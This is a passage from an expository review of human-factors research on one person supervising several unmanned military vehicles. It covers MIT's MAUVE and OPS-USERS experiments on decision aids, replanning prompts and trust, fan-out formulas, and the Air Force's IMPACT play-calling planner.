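Researchers used the Air Force simulators to test software that allocated targets and planned routes. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Mary Cummings, Paul Mitchell and Thomas Sheridan instead studied software that helps operators manage their own time. In their simulator, the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment (MAUVE), one person supervised four armed aircraft that attacked enemy air defences to a timetable. The aircraft flew themselves along routes planned before the mission, so the operator's difficulty was keeping all four on schedule as the mission changed.

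### Four aircraft and a timetable

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the fullest account. Each session lasted 30 minutes and included 19 targets, with events running about four times faster than in a real strike. At each target, the aircraft had a ten-second window to arm, then a 20-second window to fire. If the operator didn't give the order, the aircraft circled until the operator moved it on. Some targets also needed a 45-second pass to photograph the damage.

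The starting plan had the aircraft reach every target 30 seconds early and would have worked if nothing had changed. But new targets and threat areas appeared, commanders added or cancelled photographs, and an aircraft might have to return to base early. Participants faced seven such changes in one session and 13 in the other, when two or three could occur within a minute.

Operators could also ask for a later deadline, either because an aircraft was running late or to avoid having too much to do at once. If they asked *t* seconds before the deadline, the simulator agreed with probability

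P = 1 − e^(−t/450)

The formula gives a request about a 12% chance of success one minute ahead, 49% at five minutes and 86% at 15 minutes. Operators knew that earlier requests were more likely to succeed, but they did not know the formula. Each reply took five seconds, and operators could ask as often as they liked.

The experiment compared four levels of decision support, which correspond roughly to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 on the ten-step scale.

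| Name in the study | Schedule display | Arming and firing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of deadlines and arrival times | By the operator |
| Passive | A coloured timeline of the next 15 minutes | By the operator |
| Active | The timeline, with predicted busy periods highlighted and advice on which deadline to delay | By the operator |
| Super-active | The plain timeline, with a countdown of up to 30 seconds before each action | By the software, unless the operator vetoed it |

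The super-active level uses the plain timeline without the active level's advice, and automates arming and firing instead. The two levels therefore differ in the kind of help they give as much as in the amount.

Twelve people took part, ten men and two women, with an average age of 26. Nine were serving officers or members of an officer training corps, and nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated military drones. Each trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then used one level of support in both sessions, so each level had only three people.

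### Performance and situation awareness

The maximum performance score was 1,000. Operators earned points for destroying targets and photographing them, and lost points for striking a wrong target, flying through threats or returning late. In the session with seven changes, the four groups scored about the same. In the session with 13 changes, scores were generally lower, and the group that received advice scored lowest.

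Accounts differ on how much worse the active group did. Mitchell and colleagues found that it was significantly behind only the super-active group. Cummings and Mitchell report that it was behind all three others. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, compare it only with the passive group and give a p-value of 0.027. With three people in each group, one unusually weak operator could account for much of the gap, and the overall effect of the level of support was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

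Participants reported higher workload in the harder session, except those in the manual group, who found both sessions about equally demanding. Reported workload did not differ significantly between levels of support.

The results for situation awareness are harder to interpret. Operators answered questions in a chat window, such as how many targets had deadlines in the next five minutes, and observers also rated each session. Mitchell and colleagues found that the two measures disagreed and used the ratings, but Cummings and Mitchell later published the same p-values as results from the chat questions. Whichever measure produced them, the super-active group understood the current situation best, though the difference was only marginally significant. No level of support made people better at projecting what would happen next, and projection was significantly worse in the harder session.

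If the figures are observer ratings, they depend on performance. The observers scored entries into threat areas, time that aircraft spent circling unnecessarily, missed targets and the share of changes handled successfully. An operator who performed badly for any reason would almost automatically get a low rating.

### Why the advice made things worse

The adviser's forecasts of busy periods were much more reliable for the next five minutes than for 10 to 15 minutes ahead, but the display highlighted both in the same way. Participants had been told that distant forecasts were less certain. Cummings and Mitchell report that operators took this into account when they were not busy, but under pressure they treated all the predicted bottlenecks as equally likely. (One line of the paper's conclusion states the opposite, but the abstract and discussion agree, so a "not" has probably dropped out.)

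Operators with the adviser tried to clear every predicted conflict from the whole schedule. In the harder session they made an average of 27 requests for later deadlines, more than any other group, and while making them they neglected aircraft that needed immediate attention. Operators with the manual table could not easily see distant conflicts, so they never asked for a delay just to spread out their work. They dealt with the next problem and scored about as well as operators with the plain timeline.

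Mitchell and colleagues think operators overestimated the small chance of a last-minute approval. But if the simulator decided each request independently, an operator who asked every five seconds throughout the last minute would have had about a 58% chance of at least one approval. The main drawback of asking repeatedly was that the other three aircraft got no attention during that minute. Each delay also made the aircraft arrive later at its subsequent targets, which operators rarely considered.

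The timeline also seems to have caused problems. Operators in the passive and active groups often stopped looking at the map. Some flew aircraft straight through threat areas, and some tried to fire when the timeline showed a deadline had arrived, then found that the aircraft was at a different target. The manual group had to keep comparing their table with the clock on the map screen, which made them look at both.

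The result appears to contradict Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, who found management by consent best with up to four aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell treat the active level as the nearest counterpart to management by consent in MAUVE. But operators at that level weighed advice about their own future workload while still arming and firing by hand, rather than approving actions for the software to carry out. The advice therefore added decisions and removed little work.

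### Short-sighted advice

The researchers did not plant errors in the adviser, although some of the forecasts behind its advice presumably never came true. Its recommendation always removed the conflict it addressed, but was based only on that conflict and could create another one later. The adviser also could not determine which strike mattered less to the mission when two aircraft were due to fire at once.

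This makes it impossible to score acceptances and rejections as in a study with known planner errors. Nobody classified the recommendations as right or wrong, and the published counts of delay requests don't separate those the adviser suggested from those that were the operator's own idea. The experiment shows that advice can harm performance, but not how often people followed a particular bad recommendation.

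Cummings and her co-authors blame two features of the display. It highlighted possible conflicts but made late arrivals much harder to spot, even though a late arrival guaranteed a missed target and a conflict might only cause a busy moment. It also did not show how a delay would affect the rest of the schedule. Busy operators relied on whatever stood out most and requested more delays, which made them busier.

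The researchers redesigned the aid to let operators preview the effects of a delay. A small figure beside each aircraft's timeline displayed triangles for late arrivals and conflicts, and ticking a target showed how the triangles would change if the delay were granted. Fifteen new participants supervised the same missions with one of three displays: the timeline alone, a version that previewed the effects on the aircraft concerned, or a version that previewed them across all four.

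Operators performed best with the version limited to one aircraft (p = 0.004), and its users maintained situation awareness in the harder session. The version covering all four aircraft was no better than the plain timeline, although it gave more complete information. Its users switched the preview on and off an average of about 18 times, against nine for the other version, apparently because they struggled to compare the schedule before and after a delay. The best performers requested fewer delays and concentrated on late arrivals. Cummings and colleagues therefore suggest removing conflicts from the display, or leaving them to an algorithm that alerts the operator only to serious ones.

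### Inferring automation bias from wrongful strikes

The first experiment came closest to a planner error when commanders withdrew a target. A red message appeared in the chat window with a sound, and the operator had to stop the attack. Otherwise, at the super-active level, the software would follow the old plan, arming and firing as soon as the aircraft reached the target within its time window. The message gave the operator information that the planner had not taken into account and made it clear that the plan was now wrong.

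Each participant nominally had two withdrawn targets in the easier session and three in the harder one. Together, the 12 participants made one wrongful strike in the easier session and seven in the harder one, or about 4% and 19% of the nominal opportunities. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because an operator whose aircraft never reached a withdrawn target could not wrongly strike it.

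Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias because the super-active group had the best grasp of the current situation but struck more wrong targets than the passive and active groups. They think these operators were content to let the computer fire without checking its targets against the updated orders. But the difference between automation levels was far from significant (p = 0.88), and Mitchell and colleagues report that the manual group, which had no automatic firing to trust, made the most wrongful strikes. They attribute these to high workload and a habitual scanning routine. Similar pressures could have caused some of the super-active group's errors too.

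Other evidence from that group is mixed. Its three operators correctly cancelled an arming or firing 13 times. They used the veto box for five of these and changed the aircraft's plan for the other eight, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators understood the problem. They do not report what share of withdrawn targets the group caught, but with five nominal withdrawals per operator, there would have been 15. If each cancellation concerned a different withdrawn target, the group stopped most of the wrongful strikes. The operators also answered chat questions as slowly as the manual group, which suggests that they were working hard to keep track rather than sitting back.

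Even so, Cummings and Mitchell think management by exception may suit reconnaissance better than weapons release. Their view does not depend on proving automation bias.

### Estimating how many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers on ground robots had already proposed a simple formula for fan-out. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then takes to restore it. Each vehicle goes through a cycle of NT + IT and occupies the operator for only the IT part. While one vehicle works alone, the operator can therefore attend to NT/IT others:

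FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If an aircraft can fly for 300 seconds without help and then needs 50 seconds of attention, the formula gives 300/50 + 1 = 7 aircraft. These times are illustrative because the MAUVE papers report neither.

The estimate of seven aircraft is optimistic because it leaves the operator no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, that limit alone would reduce the number of aircraft from seven to about five.

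The formula also assumes that the operator responds the moment a vehicle needs help. In practice, a vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add up these queueing waits (WTQ) and waits from lost situation awareness (WTSA):

WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Time that a vehicle spends waiting while the operator works out what to do with it is already part of IT.

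If each aircraft in the example waits 12 seconds in a queue and another 88 seconds because the operator has overlooked it, fan-out falls to 300/(50 + 100) + 1 = 3, less than half the original estimate. Removing the queue would raise it only to about 3.2, whereas removing the waits caused by lost awareness would raise it to about 5.8.

The split between the two kinds of waiting roughly matches the MAUVE data. In an average session, aircraft spent 35 seconds waiting in queues and 264 seconds waiting because the operator had lost situation awareness. Lost awareness made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. With the harder session's data, the revised formula cut estimated capacity by 36% at the super-active level and by up to 67% at the others. More automation shortened the interactions, but operators still had to notice when an aircraft needed a new plan.

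These estimates warrant caution, partly because they count the time an overlooked aircraft waits as part of IT. A strict account of the operator's time would exclude this wait, since an overlooked aircraft does not occupy the operator. Cummings and Mitchell include it because the operator should have been helping the aircraft during that time, so the formula penalizes poor supervision as well as measuring capacity. They present the result as an upper limit, not a precise forecast.

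Mitchell and colleagues counted a wait as interaction if the aircraft had the operator's attention, as queueing if the operator moved to it promptly after finishing with another, and as lost awareness otherwise. Lost awareness could therefore also include aircraft the operator had deliberately given up on. One overloaded participant left an aircraft circling for more than seven minutes while he kept two others on schedule. He missed three targets, while another participant, who tried to manage all four aircraft at once, missed six. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that overloaded operators do better if they temporarily concentrate on fewer aircraft, but their detailed comparison is between these two people.

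Finally, the experimenters always used four aircraft. They put the waits they measured into the formula, but did not test whether performance broke down at the number of aircraft it predicted. The waits would also change with fleet size, since a single aircraft never has to queue behind another.

### Earlier estimates and the allocation of attention

Cummings and Mitchell found that operators in earlier simulations had controlled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* describes several of the aircraft studies. One group thought an operator could fully control two small aircraft, including their cameras, if the automation was reliable. Another tested four, six and eight combat aircraft and limited its final design to four. Cummings and her co-authors estimated five for missions like those in MAUVE.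 The figure of 12 came from the Tomahawk simulation, and a claim of eight for searching munitions was based on assuming autonomous abilities that operational systems did not yet have. All these figures come from simulations or demonstrations, and field trials with swarms provide a separate check.

An operator's capacity also depends on which vehicle they attend to next. Jacob Crandall and colleagues modelled how operators divide their attention among several robots, to predict where that attention would do most good. They concluded that such predictions should guide operators without dictating to them. The first MAUVE adviser left every decision to the operator, but its highlighting drew attention to conflicts that might never happen. Optional advice can therefore steer an operator too strongly. The same risk applies to the algorithm in MIT's later experiments, which replanned the work of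 a whole mixed fleet.

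## MIT's experiments with a replanning algorithm for a mixed vehicle network

Unlike the adviser in MAUVE, the planner in these experiments by Cummings's laboratory divided tasks among the vehicles and produced new schedules as the situation changed. The experiments used a simulator called OPS-USERS, short for Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance (a UxV is an unmanned vehicle of any kind). The US Office of Naval Research and the aircraft developer Aurora Flight Sciences sponsored the work.

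In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe the mission, in which one person supervised a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. Targets moved along paths that were unknown to the operator and not included in the software. The operator had to find as many targets as possible, track the hostile and unidentified ones, and destroy the hostile ones. Only the operator could identify a target or approve a missile launch. The software handled refuelling by itself.

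### How a plan reaches the operator

Planning starts from a list of tasks. When the operator marks a target as hostile, the software adds one task to follow it and another to destroy it. The operator can also right-click anywhere on the map to add a search task. Four vehicles may not be able to do everything on the list, so the software chooses which tasks to include and assigns each one to a vehicle.

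It makes this choice by auction, using the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Each vehicle's onboard processor works out which set of tasks would earn the vehicle the highest score, then bids on each task in the set. The bid is the amount the task would add to the score of the vehicle's plan. The vehicles exchange bids with their neighbours, and each task goes to the highest bidder. They repeat the bidding and the exchange until no two vehicles hold the same task.

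As an invented example, suppose a search task would raise the fixed-wing drone's plan from 40 points to 55 and the boat's from 30 to 39. The drone bids 15, the boat bids 9, and the drone gets the task. Neither vehicle needs the other's position or route for this. In the experiments, the software could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in less than a second.

Before the auction takes place, a computer at the ground station runs its own copy of the planner to predict the result and score it. If the predicted plan scores at least 10% more than the current one, a button on the operator's map turns green and flashes. Pressing it opens a comparison screen with three shapes, which stand for the current schedule, the software's proposal and a working copy that the operator can change. One part of each shape shows how much of the map the vehicles would search, and the other shows the share of high-,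 medium- and low-priority tasks they would carry out. More colour means a better plan.

The operator can accept the proposal, cancel and keep the current schedule, or drag a task that the software left out into the working copy, which makes the software recalculate. If the added task would need too much time or fuel, or would conflict with something of higher priority, the software removes it.

After the operator approves the tasks, the vehicles hold the real auction among themselves, and they can later swap tasks without consulting the operator. Management by consent therefore covers only the list of tasks, and software alone assigns them to vehicles. This saves the operator a great deal of work, but if the auction gave a task to an unsuitable vehicle, the operator would already have approved that task.

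### What a fixed formula leaves out

The quality of each schedule the planner proposes depends on the formula that scores it. Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe the original formula in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. It rewarded a schedule for the number of tasks it included, weighted by priority, and penalised long switching times, which depended on when the vehicles would arrive at their tasks. The designers fixed the weights before the mission began.

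Suppose that, ignoring travel, high-, medium- and low-priority tasks are worth 3, 2 and 1 points. One plan keeps watch on three medium-priority targets and scores 6. Another drops one of them to search an unexplored corner, a low-priority task, and scores 5. Then a commander sends a message that finding new targets now matters more than following old ones. That makes the second plan better, but the scores don't change because the formula doesn't include the commander's order. The software still recommends the first plan, and the operator's only cue that this is wrong is the message in the chat window.

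A fixed formula makes a planner brittle in this way. The operator can work around the problem by raising the priority of the search or dragging it into the schedule, but must first notice the mismatch and then spend time on it. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, warns that a fixed formula could therefore raise workload, because the operator has to manage the software as well as the mission.

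The comparison screen gives operators only a partial check on the software's plans. Its priority display shows much the same quantities that the formula uses, so a plan that scores well will usually look good there too. The search-area display is a better check because the original formula gave no direct credit for area. An operator could use it to notice that a higher-scoring plan would search less of the map. Neither display explains why the software ranked one plan above another. The Air Force later tested that kind of explanation with IMPACT.

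The software's search method had a weakness of its own. It divided the map into cells and gave each one a probability *p* of containing an undiscovered target. When a vehicle sees a fraction *f* of a cell, the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *f*)

If a cell had a 20% chance of containing a target and a vehicle saw half of it, the chance dropped to 10%. It could rise again later, because targets might move in from neighbouring cells. A vehicle with time to spare took the path with the best chance of revealing something new. But the computation grew exponentially with the length of the path, so the software looked only four waypoints ahead. As a result, a vehicle could keep searching nearby cells while distant ones went unvisited.

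The planner also did not account for vehicles breaking down or for targets trying to evade them. These omissions could have had little effect in the experiments, because the simulated vehicles were indestructible and the targets followed preset paths. The experiments mainly tested whether people could improve on a planner that had limited objectives and searched only a short way ahead.

### Three rates of prompting

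The planner could typically find a better schedule every ten seconds, so the researchers had to decide how often to interrupt the operator. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) compared three rates in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. Thirty-one people trained for about half an hour and then completed three ten-minute sessions. The button lit up, with a sound, about every 30 seconds in one session, every 45 in another and every 120 in the third, or roughly 20, 13 and 5 times per session. The software held back any better plans it found in between, but operators could open the comparison screen at any time.

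Rapid replanning raised operators' workload and worsened the whole system's performance. In surveys after the sessions, about 35% of participants said the planner frustrated them.

All 31 participants worked under management by consent, but the researchers used the label "consenters" only for the nine who consistently opened the comparison screen when the software prompted them, as the instructions required. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. The consenters performed significantly better than the rest, and operators who collaborated with the planner had a lower workload than those who ignored its prompts.

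Some operators who ignored the prompts to replan may have used the planner more than those who consented to them. Cummings, Clare and Hart describe operators who disregarded the software's timing and imposed rapid replans of their own, which increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

Operators who followed the prompts did better in this simulator, but this may not be why they did better, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to follow or ignore the prompts. The consenters played more video games than average, and practised gamers may cope better with a busy screen whatever they do about prompts. None of the consenters had military experience, but its effect is unclear, since Clare, Cummings and colleagues cite an earlier OPS-USERS experiment in which it made no difference to performance or workload. Poor performance was also associated with negative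 attitudes towards drones.

The consenters' advantage does not show that they caught planner errors. Operators followed a prompt by opening the comparison screen on time, and could then accept the plan, change it or cancel. The consenters changed about 30% of the proposals. As with the MAUVE adviser, the researchers planted no errors and did not classify plans as right or wrong, so there is no way to tell which changes were correct rejections and which were disuse. Every prompt also signalled a plan that was better by the software's own formula, so much of the benefit of responding could have come from keeping the schedule up to date.

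### Guided plans against unguided ones

To see what the operators added, Cummings, How and colleagues compared the nine consenters with one person who played an obedient operator. This person pressed the button at every prompt, accepted every proposal and never added a search task unprompted. Responses usually took less than half a second. The obedient operator completed 27 sessions, nine at each rate, to match the consenters' three sessions each.

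| Measure | Consenters compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | More at every rate, by 20% to 50% |
| Time that targets stayed under tracking | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference (p = 0.97) |

The gain of up to 50% was in finding targets. Cummings, How and colleagues attribute it to people's judgement about where to look, when to return to an area and when to abandon a plan that was not working. This fits a weakness of the algorithm, which searched only four waypoints ahead. Tracking requires quick calculation of many positions and movements, and the software already kept targets tracked 79% to 99% of the time. Destroying a hostile target followed simple rules once the operator had identified it, so changing the schedule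 could help little.

The planner working alone searched more area as the prompts became less frequent, and with prompts every 120 seconds it matched the guided planner. This was probably because new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next approval, which left the vehicles more time to search. Slow approval is normally a drawback of management by consent, but here it gave the vehicles time for a task that the formula undervalued. But even at that interval, the obedient operator found fewer targets than the guided search did.

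Accepting everything the planner proposed resembles the most extreme form of automation bias. Operators who did this performed considerably worse on search, but not measurably worse on tracking or attack. A single figure for how often people should overrule this planner would therefore mean little unless tied to a specific task.

The 50% may not hold for other operators or heavier workloads. It comes from the consenters, the third of operators whom the first comparison had already identified as the best performers, and only at the most favourable rate. The other 22 might have added less, or even made things worse, and Cummings, How and colleagues acknowledge that operators who refuse to collaborate can degrade the system's performance. The consenters were also busy for only 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which performance tends to suffer. People under more pressure might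 not have had time to improve the plans.

The comparison also combines two kinds of help, because the consenters could both change the proposals and add their own search tasks, while the obedient operator did neither. If most of the gain came from new search tasks, the operators were supplying knowledge that the planner lacked, and they could have done this without recognising any proposal as bad. A third condition, in which operators added searches but had to accept every proposal, would have separated the two effects.

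### Operators who set their own rate

Because so many people had ignored prompts at fixed intervals, the laboratory next let operators set the interval themselves. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, tested 29 people aged 18 to 31, about a third of them with military experience. Sixteen had taken part in an earlier OPS-USERS experiment at least a month before, and the other 13 had half an hour of practice just before the test. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could use an on-screen dial to change the interval to anything from one second to six minutes, or to switch the prompts off.

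Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions. The interval they started with influenced the ones they chose.

| Starting interval | Median interval in use | Mean interval in use | Operators who never changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 65 seconds | 12 of 29 |
| 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 70 seconds | 13 of 29 |
| 120 seconds | 93 seconds | 102 seconds | 8 of 29 |

The intervals in the table are session averages, weighted by how long each setting lasted, and exclude the ten sessions in which someone switched the prompts off. The medians are at or near the starting value because many people changed the setting little or not at all. Operators who began at 120 seconds tended to shorten the interval. In the previous experiment, too, people generally could not wait two minutes between plans, and the researchers suspect boredom was the cause.

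The dial set how often the software prompted operators, but on average they opened the comparison screen at about the same rate whatever interval they started with (p = 0.47). That rate varied more between operators when the starting interval was long. An earlier account of this work, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, concluded that operators favoured particular intervals wherever they started. The two findings are compatible if people have a natural pace for reviewing plans and only loosely adjust the prompts to match it.

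Workload no longer differed between the three starting rates, whether measured by the share of time operators were busy or by their own ratings. Clare, Maere and Cummings take this as a sign that operators regulated their own workload successfully, which is plausible because a short fixed interval had previously raised workload. But being able to adjust the rate did not improve performance overall.

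The starting interval still affected performance. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when it was 30 seconds, and destroyed the most hostile targets when it was 45. This is hard to explain, because the starting interval did not affect how often operators actually replanned, on average, and the intervals they chose did not correlate with any measure of performance. The extra interruptions early in a session may have hurt performance. The sessions also used different scenarios, and although the researchers designed these to be equally difficult, they do not say whether particular scenarios went with particular starting intervals. If they did go together, a slightly harder scenario could account for some of the difference.

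The earlier account also found a trade-off. With more replanning, the system destroyed more targets but tracked them less well, so the best rate depends on which matters more to the mission. The pace people preferred does not measure how carefully they examined each plan.

### Letting the operator change the formula

Prompts determine when an operator sees a plan, but they can't correct a formula that omits the commander's orders, so Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested whether operators could correct it during a mission. They identified five possible goals for the planner: covering area, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel.

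Thirty people, mostly students, with an average age of 21, worked in three groups of ten. One group had the original fixed formula. The second could select one of the five objectives at a time. The third could select any combination. A selected objective had a weight of 1.0 in the formula, and an unselected one had 0.05. The exception was destroying targets, which had a weight of zero when unselected so that the planner would not schedule attacks the operator had not asked for. The button now flashed when a new plan scored at least 5% higher than the current one.

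Each person supervised the usual four vehicles through two 20-minute missions with ten hidden targets. The orders stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes, by chat message, in the other. Operators first had to cover as much area as possible without destroying anything, and then search two particular parts of the map under the same restriction. In the third period, their tasks in order of priority were close tracking, saving fuel and attacking hostile targets. In the last five minutes, destroying all hostile targets became a high priority. As in the earlier example, the planner's fixed formula no longer matched the commander's objectives after such changes, and the operator's cue was a chat message.

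Changing the objectives made no significant difference to the area searched, the targets found and tracked, or the hostile targets destroyed over whole missions. But in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders gave priority to finding targets, operators who could select only one objective found more targets than either of the other groups.

The same group made the most serious mistakes. Three of its ten members destroyed a hostile target during the ten minutes when the orders forbade it, and none of the 20 people in the other two groups did. A Fisher exact test comparing the group with the other two combined gives a p-value of about 0.03, though the difference from the group that could tick several objectives is not significant by itself. Clare, Cummings and colleagues could not tell whether inexperience, poor training or the design of the screen was responsible, but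 they suspect that constantly adjusting the formula was to blame. Operators limited to one objective changed it 28 times per mission on average as they tried one setting after another to get an acceptable plan, compared with 12 times for those who could combine objectives.

All ten people with the fixed formula obeyed the ban, although their planner's formula did not include it. They had to approve each missile launch individually, which seems to have been a sound safeguard. The researchers do not report how many forbidden attacks the planner scheduled for them or how many of its other proposals conflicted with the current orders. The experiment therefore shows whether people obeyed the orders, but not what share of the wrong plans they caught.

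The clearest benefit of combining objectives was better situation awareness. Operators learned from chat messages that some unidentified targets were friendly and others hostile, and had to relabel them. Those who could combine objectives relabeled targets more accurately than those with the fixed formula (p = 0.003) and answered some chat questions faster, although they were no busier overall. They also tended to answer questions about the mission more accurately, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057). These tests treat each person's two missions as if they came from different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

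Operators who could combine objectives also rated their performance and confidence highest, though they did no better on the main measures and were no more satisfied with the plans. One wrote of the planner, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Others complained that vehicles sat idle while tasks went unassigned. Some of these complaints may have been justified, and others may have come from people who could not see the fuel limits or other constraints behind a plan. The participants had less than an hour to learn the system and knew little about how the algorithm worked.

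Forest and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap between what people prefer and what scores well, in a small study of six people planning drone missions in advance. Operators produced the best plans, judged by target value and time taken, with a version that did not let them adjust the formula, but they gave their highest ratings to the version that gave them the most control. Afterwards, they explained that they had also weighed risk and other factors that the instructions did not emphasise. This complicates the idea of a planner error, because when an operator rejects a plan that scores well, the formula may be missing something important or the operator may be pursuing a goal that was not part of the task.

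### Shifting trust before the mission

The people who worked best with the planner in the three-rate experiment tended to be gamers. But Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) later reported in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that people who often played computer and video games were more prone to trust automation too much. Before simulated missions, the researchers primed three groups of operators to try to give each a different initial level of trust in the planner. Among gamers, the priming that lowered trust led to 10% better system performance than the priming that raised it.

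The experiment grew out of a computer model in Clare's (2013) *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, which simulated how the system's performance, the operator's perception of it, trust, interventions and workload affect one another over time. Clare first tested the model on three sets of experimental data, then used it to look for changes in design and training that would improve performance. According to the thesis, the model accurately predicted the effect of priming. Because the prediction came before the data were collected, it is more persuasive than an explanation fitted afterwards, but the 10% effect applies to gamers and not to operators in general.

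The two findings about gamers can both be right if they concern different steps. In the three-rate experiment, consenters did well, perhaps because they opened the comparison screen on time, and they still changed about three proposals in ten. Too much trust would show up at the next step, when the operator accepts whatever is on the screen. The obedient operator responded to every prompt but found fewer targets than the consenters because nobody was redirecting the search. On this reading, a good operator of OPS-USERS trusts the planner enough to look at each new plan but still changes some of them.

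The MIT researchers did not test that interpretation directly. The less trusting gamers may have achieved the 10% gain in system performance by rejecting more bad plans, adding more search tasks or spending their time differently. The gain may also depend on the simulator. Lower trust is likely to help when people can improve on the planner, as they could when searching for targets in OPS-USERS. In tracking, where the consenters added nothing measurable, extra interventions would mostly have wasted time, so a mission that was mostly tracking might have favoured the more trusting gamers.

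## IMPACT, the Air Force's multi-vehicle planner

The Air Force Research Laboratory's IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) gave operators more direct control than MIT's OPS-USERS simulator. In OPS-USERS, operators could add tasks and change priorities, but software alone decided which vehicle did what. An IMPACT operator calls a play by naming a manoeuvre and a place, and the software proposes a vehicle and a route. The operator can accept the proposal, change parts of it or, in the later version, steer the vehicle by hand.

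The laboratory led several US military services in a joint project to develop IMPACT, a prototype control station. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, report that the project combined software that allocates vehicles, plans routes and recommends courses of action. They conclude that it lets one person effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles. The components run on a framework called Fusion, which Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues (2015), in *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)*, describe as connecting planners, monitoring services and simulations to a single operator interface.

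The mission is to defend a simulated military base. Aircraft, ground vehicles and boats patrol until something happens, such as the approach of an unidentified boat, and the operator then sends one or more of them to deal with it. Routine duties include inspecting the ammunition store every 30 minutes. A separate sensor operator watches the video from the vehicles and reports what it shows, so the IMPACT operator has an easier job per vehicle than the drone operators Porat and colleagues studied, who also had to run the cameras.

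### Where plays come from

Play-calling goes back to work in the 2000s by Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller (a different Miller from the one who wrote the thesis on ALOA). They based it on how people delegate to each other. A supervisor can say "watch the gate", or can specify who should go, by which road and for how long, and a competent subordinate fills in whatever the supervisor left out. Miller and Parasuraman argued in 2007 that operators should be able to instruct automation just as flexibly. This requires the operator and the software to share a model of each task and its subtasks. The two researchers called their prototype Playbook, after the set of moves that a sports team learns in advance and can carry out on a single call.

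Parasuraman, Miller and others tested a simple version in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. One person supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Plays raised the success rate and shortened the games when the opponents were unpredictably aggressive or defensive. Operators did best when they could both call plays and steer robots by waypoints, though this slightly increased their workload. In a third experiment, flexible interfaces helped people supervising four robots but not those supervising eight. Operators could see when a play was wrong for the opponents' behaviour by watching them. The researchers scored games won and time taken, which do not show how often operators recognised an unsuitable play.

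NASA and the Air Force later studied teams using plays. Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, had six pairs of young men, who were friends or colleagues, share three or five simulated drones. All played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown drones or served in the military. One partner watched a city building's exit, and the other watched a suburban road. During eight-minute missions, they marked civilian vehicles, tracked military ones and struck any that suddenly displayed a gun, after confirming it with a second drone's camera. Either partner could ask the other to hand over a drone.

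The pairs worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, they steered every drone and camera themselves. In the second, they also had sensor tools, which showed where each camera was pointing, kept the size of the picture constant or pointed several cameras at the same spot. In the third, they had plays for watching a place, patrolling a route and preparing a strike. The strike play locked the cameras on the target and put a laser and a missile on standby, but the operator still had to fire.

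| Measure | Manual | Sensor tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles correctly struck | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to strike in the city | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28 s | 32 s | 24 s |
| Overall score, weighted by priority | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Plays were clearly better than the sensor tools. Their advantage over manual control is less certain, because the difference in overall score was not statistically significant. The score ignores speed, though, and in the city, operators with plays struck in about half the time manual control took. The analysis treats the 12 people as independent although partners shared drones and affected each other's results, so even the significant differences are somewhat uncertain. Self-rated workload was about the same in all three conditions,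 near the middle of the scale.

Participants with plays or tools answered about 0.5 fewer chat messages per mission than those working manually. Fern and colleagues say this may be a sign of tunnel vision, but note that participants had little experience with the aids.

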